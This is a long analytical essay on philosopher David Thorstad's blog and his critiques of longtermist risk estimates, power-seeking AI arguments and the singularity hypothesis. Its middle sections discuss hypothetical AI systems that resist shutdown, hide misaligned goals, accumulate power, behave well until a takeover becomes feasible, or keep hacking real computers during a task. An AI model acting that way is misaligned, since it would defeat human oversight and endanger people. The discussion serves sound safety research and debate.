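# David Thorstad's Reflective Altruism and the debate over its criticism of AI-risk arguments

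## The blog, its author and the dispute over criticism from inside

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of using money and careers that do the most good. Nielsen (2022), who published long notes on why he is not a member, describes a founding idea of the movement as working out how to benefit others as much as possible and then acting on the answer. Much of the movement's early effort went to global health. A growing share now goes to existential risk, especially from AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

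The reasoning behind that shift relies on expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives, for example, has an expected value of a thousand lives. Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go well is a moral priority, and in strong versions the most important one. About 10^10 people are alive today, and longtermists write that 10^30 or even 10^50 might live later. With numbers that large, even a minute reduction in the chance of extinction has a far higher expected value than almost anything a donor could do for people alive now.

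David Thorstad accepts most of the moral theory in that argument but rejects its conclusion. He studied philosophy and mathematics at Haverford College and took a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard. In 2020 he became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which did foundational academic research on how to do good most effectively. He has said he came to the subject mostly because it was a job. He became an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University in autumn 2023. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an early 2025 episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical, the hosts introduced him as a senior research affiliate of the Oxford institute. His other specialty is bounded rationality, the study of what reason requires of agents with limited time and brainpower, and his CV lists papers on both this and existential risk. He also edited *Essays on Longtermism*, a peer-reviewed Oxford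 University Press volume with 30 substantive chapters, with Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett.

Thorstad knows the literature from the inside, but when a reader asked why he did not post everything on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, he answered that he is not an effective altruist. He said he needs some distance from the movement, both in which readers he answers to and in how others see him.

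### From *Ineffective Altruism* to *Reflective Altruism*

Thorstad launched the blog in December 2022 as *Ineffective Altruism*. He told forum readers that he did not want to ridicule the movement or help destroy it, though the name suggested otherwise. In *Blog update* (2023), five months in, he conceded that the name had "hit much harder" than he intended, had misled readers about the seriousness of the content, and overlapped with an older online discourse he wanted no part of. An early commenter had complained that the first posts on climate risk mostly set one EA author against another and did not live up to so hostile a title. By May 2023 he had renamed the blog *Reflective Altruism*, and in 2024 he finished moving it to a matching web address.

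Thorstad first planned to write two or three short posts a week, but he found that readers preferred longer ones and moved to weekly essays of 3,000 to 5,000 words. After starting at Vanderbilt, he cut back to one every two weeks. To his surprise, the harder posts kept their readers, while the lighter series he had written as filler drew fewer visits. He groups nearly all his posts into thematic series, several of which restate one of his academic papers for a wider audience.

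| Series | Subject | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* | His paper on high risk and the value of reducing it | 9 parts, complete |
| *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* | His paper on errors in longtermist calculations | 5 parts, complete |
| *Against the singularity hypothesis* | His paper on self-improving AI | 6 parts, complete |
| *The scope of longtermism* | His paper on how many decisions longtermism governs | 3 parts by December 2024 |
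| *Exaggerating the risks* | Risk estimates for climate, AI and biology | 20 parts by January 2026 |
| *Epistemics* | How the movement forms and shares beliefs | 10 parts by December 2025 |
| *Billionaire philanthropy* | Donors, taxation and democracy | 7 parts by December 2024 |
| *Harms* | Costs of work on existential risk | 4 parts by December 2024 |
| *Human biodiversity* | Race science in and near the movement | 4 parts by December 2024 |
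| *Papers I learned from* | Other philosophers' work | 3 parts by December 2024 |
| *Belonging* | Inclusion and misconduct | 4 parts, paused |
| *Academics review What we owe the future* | Reviews of William MacAskill's book on longtermism | 3 parts, paused |
| *The good it promises* | A volume of critical essays on EA | 7 parts, paused |
| *Getting it right* | What the movement does well | 4 parts by March 2026 |

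Thorstad's book *Beyond Longtermism*, which is meant to tie the papers together, has progressed more slowly than the blog. In December 2024 he was writing it and hoped to start a companion series in 2025, but warned that publishers might want him to wait. A year later he still referred to the book as a manuscript.

### Shared premises, disputed steps

Thorstad disputes longtermism's empirical claims and arithmetic, whereas most of its philosophical critics attack its ethics. He questions how high the risks are, how long they will last and how many people will ever live. He leaves most of the ethics unchallenged, and wrote in his 2023 update that he accepts, or is sympathetic to, consequentialism (the rightness of an act depends on its results), totalism (a world is better the more total welfare it contains, future lives included), expected value maximisation, and even fanaticism (the willingness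 to let tiny probabilities of enormous value decide a choice). If he is right, longtermists cannot dismiss his criticism as a difference in values.

He calls the plan of the book "shedding zeroes". Longtermists say that their best options beat the alternatives by many orders of magnitude, perhaps ten or fifteen. Thorstad wants each objection to remove some of those zeroes, rather than looking for a single refutation. He told the Bio(un)ethical hosts, in a passage that one of them later posted on the EA Forum, that audiences usually answer that a longtermist can accept the loss. Perhaps there is only one chance in 10^8 that the longtermist's critics are right about future population, which removes eight orders of magnitude, and one in 10^9 that they are right about future risk, which removes nine. The longtermist's case could survive either loss alone, but together they remove seventeen orders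 of magnitude, more than the fifteen it started with.

The calculation works only if the two claims are independent. A world in which well-behaved superintelligent AI lowers risk might well also be one in which vast numbers of digital minds exist. In that case, the second concession would reduce the estimate by much less than nine orders of magnitude. Thorstad's warning against using the same reply twice still holds, but the size of the reduction depends on how the two claims are related.

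Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, named the audience's answer and discussed it at greater length. His example is the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level, and stay there, if humanity survives the present period. He had argued that this hypothesis was initially implausible and had too little evidence behind it. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that a 1% credence in a model with extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog calculated that if an estimate of 10^52 happy future people has a 0.01% chance of being right, there are still 10^48 expected people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then add 10^28 expected lives.

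Thorstad objects that anyone can make up a story about the far future and assign it a probability. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols without end, and says he would give it a probability below 10^-100. There are countless such stories, many of them incompatible, and the probabilities of incompatible stories cannot add up to more than one, so nearly all of them must start with a tiny probability. Giving a 1% probability to the claim that risk will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries and then stay low for a million years therefore requires an argument, and stating the figure does not supply one.

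Chappell replied in a comment on the EA Forum copy of the post. He wrote that reasonable people differ over what is implausible before the evidence comes in, and that he finds some of Thorstad's own near-certainties extreme. His example was Thorstad's apparent assumption that interstellar settlement could not happen within two thousand years. He called it "stacking the deck" to insist that only the other side must argue its way up from a probability near zero. He has a point that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to change someone else's mind. But he has not shown that a highly specific, million-year claim deserves a probability anywhere near 1%, and his original reply depends on that figure.

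Thorstad does not give a probability of his own, saying only that it is "not at all obvious" that the figure lies near 1%, or near 10^-5, or near 10^-15. In comments on the EA Forum, he explained that effective altruists expect writers to state a personal probability, but academic referees would strike one out as unsupported by the paper, and academic readers dislike being told what to think. So when he calls the arguments for a hypothesis "inconclusive", a philosopher may take him to mean that the hypothesis is probably hopeless, while an effective altruist may think he still gives it a few per cent. This ambiguity is a problem because the dispute is about how many orders of magnitude to take off the probability.

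### Peer review and what it costs

The remaining parts of *Epistemics* deal with how the movement forms its beliefs. Thorstad covers its choice of historical examples, the declining role of cost-effectiveness analysis, extraordinary claims made on ordinary evidence, legitimate authority, and the use of irony to cover sincere but awkward opinions. He also devotes a part to peer review, which he had already raised in *Epistemics (Part 1: Introduction)*. Effective altruists tend to publish through blog posts, forum threads, podcasts and reports that foundations commission. These reach people quickly, while scholarly work must first pass anonymous review by independent experts. He told forum readers that it would be better if more of the literature had gone through that process, and noted the irony of saying so in a forum comment about his blog, which he admits is largely unvetted. He says his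 papers are much better than his posts.

Thorstad holds his own work to the standard of peer review. By December 2024 he had written five papers on longtermism and existential risk and published four of them, in venues that include *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, two of the leading journals in moral philosophy. Peer review takes time, however. "Against the singularity hypothesis" was a working paper in 2022 and came out in a journal in 2024, and ChatGPT was released in between. The draft was available on the institute's website throughout, but the debate had moved on by the time the reviewed version appeared.

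Editors and referees also bring their own views to a paper. Thorstad reports that the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on theorems about power-seeking AI because the editor thought its targets were so weak that criticising them might lend them legitimacy. A referee for "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk" found one sentence too mild. The draft said that under many assumptions the value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical", and the published version says that under many assumptions short-term interventions are better. Thorstad made the change because those were the assumptions his audience wanted to discuss. Anonymous reviewers who are philosophers and already think longtermism is silly will catch a bad inference, but they are less likely to catch overconfidence in the direction they favour.

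### Who answers the critic

In December 2024, a philosopher who reads the blog wrote that the papers had appeared in the discipline's best journals, yet 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker, seemed to have acknowledged them briefly and then ignored them. The reader argued that if longtermist calculations leave out background risk (the existential risk that remains, now and in later centuries, after one particular threat has been reduced), the natural response is to publish new calculations that include it, but had seen none.

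Five months later, Mathers (2025) put the question to the whole forum in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, adding that there is little point in asking for serious criticism if people then mostly ignore it. One commenter pointed to a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities of models of future risk and population, which partly provides what the earlier reader wanted. Another suggested a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, but Mathers noted that it was older than Thorstad's posts. No one produced an official reply from a leading organisation.

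The bluntest answer came from a commenter named Trammell, who knows Thorstad well. He wrote that every important argument in the papers "was refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written". Experts skim such an argument, see nothing new and move on, while newcomers conclude that nobody has replied. By the time the arguments had spread and Thorstad had made some new ones, the few people able to respond had mostly turned to questions about AI. Another commenter instead blamed longtermism's loss of momentum after the collapse in late 2022 of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. Only three of the forum's twenty top posts on longtermism came from the last three years.

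Trammell's account is a plausible explanation of the silence, whether or not the old rebuttals succeed. It is not very flattering to the organisations, because an adviser who thinks a published objection already has an answer can say so in a paragraph with a reference. Thorstad has also neglected an objection. Trammell emailed him one to the time of perils paper in November 2024 and followed up in February, but by May had heard only that Thorstad was too busy to consider it.

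Thorstad himself does not complain of neglect. Thorstad (2026), in *Getting it right (Part 4: Criticism)*, counts at least 115 EA Forum posts that discuss his work, though this may include some of his own essays, which an unaffiliated account has been copying onto the forum. Effective altruists also invite him to speak and come up to argue with him afterwards. This is consistent with the complaint of December 2024, which was about the institutions that direct money and careers. Those institutions have not shown that he changed anything they do, even though individual effective altruists read him closely.

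Thorstad's case for criticism from inside draws on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people reason mainly to win arguments for what they already believe. A person reasoning alone is therefore biased, and a group of like-minded people grows more extreme. A mixed group can do much better, because someone will defend the right answer and the others can often recognise a good argument they could not have found themselves. Mercier and Sperber add that discussion helps most when people have different ideas but a common goal. A critic who wants to do the most good and accepts expected value, but doubts the numbers, meets those conditions better than one who rejects the whole enterprise. Several readers value the blog for this reason, and one wrote in 2023 that other critiques of EA lacked its rigour and charity.

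Criticism also has real drawbacks. The essay *Criticism is sanctified in EA* argues that criticism, like any other work, should justify the effort it takes. Answering an attack in public feels urgent and important but is often neither. Another forum writer claimed that there are almost no examples of public criticism clearly improving a project, and that it has clearly driven valuable people away. That claim concerned teams of fewer than ten staff, however, and the worry applies poorly to famous books and widely quoted risk estimates, whose writers can withstand criticism.

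Mathers raised a subtler difficulty in passing. Thorstad infers from several mistakes in longtermist estimates that there are probably more. But he has looked for errors that make the future seem too valuable, and probably not as hard for errors that make it seem not valuable enough. Three mistakes found this way are evidence of careless work, but much weaker evidence of whether a full correction would raise or lower the estimates. In *Getting it right*, Thorstad praises the movement's giving, global health work and ambition, which balances the blog's tone but doesn't correct for the one-sided search.

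### Money and independence

Some of the funding for Thorstad's work comes from the people he criticises. In 2023 he asked Manifund, a site where EA-aligned donors fund small projects, for $1,000 to cover two years of web hosting, a Twitter subscription and text-to-speech software, and promised to take no salary. He warned donors in the application that, if they thought near-term existential risk was very high, he "might be among the worst people ever born". Within twelve hours Austin Chen of Manifund had given him $2,000. Chen wrote that he had many disagreements with the work but thought it kept longtermist causes honest, and admitted that $1,000 would have been enough. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly backs work on humanity's long-term survival, paid for Thorstad's paper on power-seeking theorems and was still funding his research in March 2026. He has also consulted for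 Open Philanthropy and disclosed a grant from the Templeton Foundation for unrelated work.

If the money affects his judgement, it would probably make him gentler. The content of his work shows little sign of that, and he drafted some of his most damaging papers while employed by the Global Priorities Institute. On tone, he has told forum readers that he has at times been frightened and that he sometimes changes how he speaks so that people will listen. His university post makes him less dependent on EA funders than he was in 2022, but it also brings him closer to the referees described above, who reward severity. He also now has a readership and a book that depend on his continuing to disagree.

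The movement has also paid for criticism through contests. In 2022 the EA Forum ran a $120,000 contest for criticism and "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to find the flaws in a view), and in 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for challenges to its thinking about AI. At Manifund's rate, the first sum would have funded the blog for 120 years. A contest attracts many people who would never have kept up a blog, and it lets the sponsor choose the question. But it ends when the prizes are awarded, with no second round in which an author responds and the critic replies. Thorstad rightly cites the totals as proof of good faith, but they only show that the sponsors wanted criticism and don't show how anyone used the entries.

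Open Philanthropy's commissioned reviews came closer to the journal model. It hired academics to assess some of its better-known reports, and Thorstad was one of the reviewers of the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. But Open Philanthropy was free not to act on the reviews. By Thorstad's account, some were unenthusiastic, and Open Philanthropy did not always act on them. He has suggested that anyone who commissions such reviews should think beforehand about how they will respond to a negative verdict.

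## Are AI systems likely to seek power over humanity?

In *Exaggerating the risks*, the longest series on his blog, Thorstad argues that leading estimates of existential risk are too high, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Parts 2 to 5 cover climate change, Parts 6 to 8 cover Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and Parts 9 to 17 cover biological risk, including the worry that language models will help people make biological weapons. He has since returned to AI. Part 20, which appeared on the EA Forum on 1 January 2026, discusses the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

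Thorstad usually takes a published probability, collects the arguments its author gives for it, and asks whether together they could support the number. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)*, Thorstad (2023) examined the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. Ord's chapter covers laboratory escapes, the Soviet bioweapons programme and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad found that Ord and the experts who doubt him agree on most of this. Ord reported the Soviet programme's 9,000 scientists and huge stockpiles, for example, but left out how far the programme remained from a weapon that could change the outcome of a battle. Thorstad concluded that Ord had given very little argument for such a high figure.

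One reader replied that Ord's estimate covers the period up to 2100, and that amateur biology could be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023 even if there is no evidence of that yet. The objection is fair, because this kind of criticism, like Thorstad's work on AI, can show that an estimate lacks support but not that the true number is lower.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy in 2021, and a shorter version appeared in *Essays on Longtermism*, which Thorstad co-edited. He broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The labels below are Thorstad's.

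| Premise | Content | Carlsmith's figure (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Power-Seeking | Some of these misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% |
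| Disempowerment | The problem grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six figures multiply to about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, called the 5% estimate much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

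Thorstad concentrates on the support for Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking. Both rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as power or survival, serve almost any final goal, so many different agents will pursue them. If power helps with almost any goal, systems with all sorts of goals have a reason to seek it, and engineers will struggle to find a useful goal that doesn't give a system that reason.

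### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's objection in the blog was that this claim runs together what would help an agent and what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the point by separating three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
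- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically.

Thorstad argues that Carlsmith's conclusion needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but that many writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization and then assume or argue that the rest follows. He offers himself as a counterexample. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that the degree of pursuit matters. Like most people, he very much hopes to receive his salary each month, but far fewer people would rob a bank, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because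 most people find the prospect unappealing.

The example separates the claims well, but it doesn't show which of them is true of AI. Thorstad's scruples keep him from robbing the bank, and the dispute is about whether AI systems will have scruples.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also stronger than Carlsmith's argument requires. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, whereas Thorstad wants an argument that a wide range of agents are likely to. If his objections persuaded a reader to cut Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 10%, the overall risk would fall from about 5% to about 1.3%, which most people would still find alarming. Thorstad defends the high bar by arguing that governments and donors now give existential risk from AI unprecedented attention, which should rest on an equally strong argument. This defence is reasonable if they are acting because they believe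 catastrophe is likely, but much less persuasive if they are acting on a 1% risk, since regulators in aviation and nuclear power take expensive precautions against far smaller risks.

### Would misaligned systems go that far?

A common informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, meaning AI systems whose goals or behaviour don't match what people want from them, and that these agents would pursue some things to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad answers that this notion of misalignment is too broad, because it includes harmless systems, such as one that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that cares so much about something else that a feasible amount of it would outweigh disempowerment.

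Defenders point to known ways that training goes wrong. Designers often reward a proxy for what they want. One simulated agent, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to have enough test subjects. A system can also learn a goal that works in training and fails elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Such faults may be hard to find, because advanced systems are difficult to interpret and a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them.

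Thorstad accepts that all of this can happen to some degree, but sees no reason to think it will scale to catastrophe. Many of the examples involve very simple agents, and Russell's machine takes a badly worded instruction literally, which modern language models rarely do. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, whether it would consider giving all living humans tumours if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its answer was no, with the right moral reasons. He adds that no known case of a goal failing to carry over is nearly as extreme as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

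GPT-4o's answer is good evidence against Russell's version of the danger, in which the machine does not understand what people meant. It is weak evidence about what a model would do during a long task with real tools. It also can't rule out deception, because an aligned model and a deceptive one would give the same reply. Thorstad makes this point shortly before the example, noting that a system trying to disempower humanity would gain nothing by telling us.

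### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to strengthen the argument by proving theorems about power-seeking. Thorstad's main example is the work of Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose 2021 paper *Optimal policies tend to seek power* led to several follow-ups. Thorstad's earlier draft, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges and also covered an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. The 2026 version keeps three and focuses on Turner and colleagues.

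In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent moves among a finite set of states and receives a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. The power of a state is roughly the value of the best plan available from it, averaged over the rewards the agent might have. This value excludes the starting state's own reward, so that power measures only influence over the future. They then ask what holds for "most" rewards, meaning most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states.

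They prove that a state with more options has at least as much power for most of these shuffles. One state counts as having more options than another if the futures reachable from it include a copy of those reachable from the other, perhaps with the states relabelled. They also prove that when an agent must choose between two separate regions, moving to the one with more options tends to be optimal.

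These results bear on AI risk because the model represents shutdown as a single state that leads only to itself. Suppose a patient agent can settle in any of five states, one of which is shutdown, and its highest reward is equally likely to be in any of them. Shutdown is then its best choice only one time in five. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

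Thorstad calls his first challenge premise shifting. Resistance to shutdown explains why people could not stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not explain why the system would try. The conjecture about resources would help fill that gap, but Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for it. They use "power" to mean only being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which an agent could want in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. An agent that likes to keep its options open also might not want to disempower humans. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that doing so might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

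The threat-durability challenge concerns whether engineers could easily fix the problem. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and nothing in Dreamland affects the outside world. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of every future available elsewhere in the model. Turner and colleagues' own theorem then implies that most agents should tend to enter Dreamland.

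If that conclusion is right, engineers could remove the threat by telling AI systems about Dreamland. A natural reply is that an intelligent agent would recognize the Dreamland states as much alike and value the whole network about as much as a single shutdown state. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument, because if a thousand ways of counting sheep matter no more than one shutdown state, then counting the states on each side of a choice does little to predict what an agent will choose.

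I think—

so a defender of the theorems might answer—that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways an agent would care about, while the states inside it do not. That is plausible. But it is an assumption about what agents care about, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to do without one.

Thorstad's remaining challenge, motivational inertness, concerns the shuffling of rewards. An agent acts on the values it has. What it would do with shuffled values matters only if it could easily have ended up with them. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of shuffles that would lead him to commit crimes, but hardly changes the chance that he would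 have become a criminal. He thinks the same holds for a superintelligent system with decent, if imperfect, training data and some capacity for moral learning.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the theorems to account for training. They proved that an agent whose goal is compatible with the rewards it received in training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result assumes that training leaves the agent's goals in new situations fairly open, whereas the old-lady example assumes that upbringing has settled them. Neither a theorem nor an analogy can establish which assumption better fits a modern AI system, because that depends on how training works.

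### Tarsney's defence of a weaker claim

Tarsney replied to Gallow and to the earlier version of Thorstad's paper in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the idea contains an important truth. His model drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time. In the model, an agent faces a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, and it picks the plan with the highest expected value by its own judgment.

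Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by generating them at random. The random process treats all outcomes alike, allows any pattern of preferences, and almost certainly produces an agent that cares about something. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways, which give results of varying strength.

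| Sense of "more power" | What the stronger position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the weaker position, and more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the weaker position, with room to adjust each in any direction | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the weaker position's lotteries, and more | At least half the time |
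| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, with room to adjust each in any direction | More than half the time |

Survival is a simple example, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, namely whatever happens without it. If the agent survives, it can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others too. Tarsney also shows that an agent may accept some loss or risk to reach a more powerful position, so its preference for power does more than break ties.

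These rankings leave many choices undecided, however, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could serve the same purpose. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each, or it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first option, because ruling out the bad outcome guarantees one it likes, while the second option gives it only an 11/12 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. Which option gives more useful power depends on what the agent wants, so an observer who knows nothing about its goals cannot predict its choice.

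The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than absolute power for an agent of this kind, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about systems with a good chance of gaining such power, and relatively little about systems in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices.

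This is a better argument for Goal Pursuit than the one Thorstad found in Turner and colleagues, and Thorstad does not answer it in his 2026 version. But it does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Tarsney points out that power need not come at anyone's expense. His example is a group of friends so deferential that any one of them could decide the pizza toppings, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney also does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he says it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard. He and Thorstad both think that a prediction about a particular system needs evidence about how its goals came about.

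Carlsmith's original claim was also more conditional than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he wrote that a system already pursuing problematic objectives would generally have incentives, "other things equal", to gain power. In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he spelled out more of the conditions. The system must be able to plan, care about consequences over a long enough period, and prefer seizing power to its best peaceful alternative. That preference can take into account the kind of scruple in Thorstad's bank example. But it also depends on the chance of success, so a system that behaves well while a takeover is hopeless might behave differently once a takeover becomes easy.

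### What better evidence would look like

Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o consists of answers in a conversation. Models' actions would be better evidence, though they might bear on only one of his claims. Suppose a company asks a model to break into some computers and tells it the exercise is a simulation. The computers are real, and the model comes across signs of this but carries on.

Such a case would weaken Thorstad's reply to the argument from misalignment, because a model that could explain why breaking into a stranger's computer is wrong would have done it anyway. It would offer much less support for Goal Pursuit. The company asked for the break-ins, so they would not show the model seeking access as a means to a goal of its own. The case would provide no direct evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since recklessness in a task is very different from an attempt to disempower humanity.

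A clean record would also be hard to interpret, because a model too weak to take over would look safe whatever its values. Its weakness would be evidence against Disempowerment, the premise that power-seeking would grow until humanity had lost all power, but only while it lasted. The record would give little support to Thorstad's suggestion that moral understanding will keep advanced systems from going badly wrong.

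Tarsney's analysis and Carlsmith's later essay both imply that an AI system's temptation to seek power grows with its chance of success. Good behaviour by systems with no chance of success is therefore weak evidence about how systems with much greater capabilities would behave.

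## Would self-improving AI grow explosively?

If an AI system's incentive to seek power grows with its chance of success, it matters how quickly such systems could become far more capable than people. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds humans. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in the 1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity could design an even better machine, and so on.

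Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* takes its definition of the hypothesis from a 2012 anthology edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. The definition has three parts: a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad's quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. The discontinuity comes when machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he disputes the claim of accelerating growth.

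A quantity that grows exponentially rises by the same percentage every year. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises, fast enough that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a hyperbolic model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Thorstad's comparison shows how much stronger that assumption is than exponential growth.

| Growth | Time to a thousandfold gain |
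|---|---|
| Exponential, 2% a year | Almost 350 years |
| Exponential, doubling every two years | 20 years |
| Bostrom's hyperbolic model | 17.9 months (infinite at 18 months) |

The growth also has to last. Thorstad's cautionary example is a 1960 model of world population, which fitted a hyperbola to the historical record and projected an infinite population in 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give the exact date as Friday 13 November. That date has now passed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

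### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that sustained hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim, so it starts with a low probability and needs very good evidence. Defenders of the claim answer that economic growth has accelerated over the long run. The economist Michael Kremer found that growth rates had risen over the last million years roughly in proportion to population. That makes acceleration less strange than Thorstad suggests, though it took place over millennia and population growth is no longer accelerating.

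His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research on computer chips has also become less productive. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in far more labour and capital while the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold.

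Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps without limit but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can suddenly build those a thousand times faster. Chips also face physical constraints. When Thorstad wrote, the best transistors were only about ten atoms across, circuits were close to overheating, and a new chip plant cost billions of dollars.

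Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows as fast as hardware has to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in that time, and explain what that means.

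The draft dates from 2022, so these data are now mostly out of date, but the last argument had a weakness even then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo, the rating system for chess and Go, is a logarithmic scale. A steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same record is linear or exponential depending on the scale. Thorstad invited critics to produce a plausible measure that does rise exponentially. The time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is now one such measure. It tracks the length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete. Ord warns against relying on it, because a system could reach an infinite time horizon on those tasks and still lack abilities that they don't test, such as creativity or learning on the job.

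### Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad acknowledges that none of the five reasons shows that an explosion is impossible. He uses them to set a standard that arguments for an explosion must meet, and then examines the two best-known philosophical arguments.

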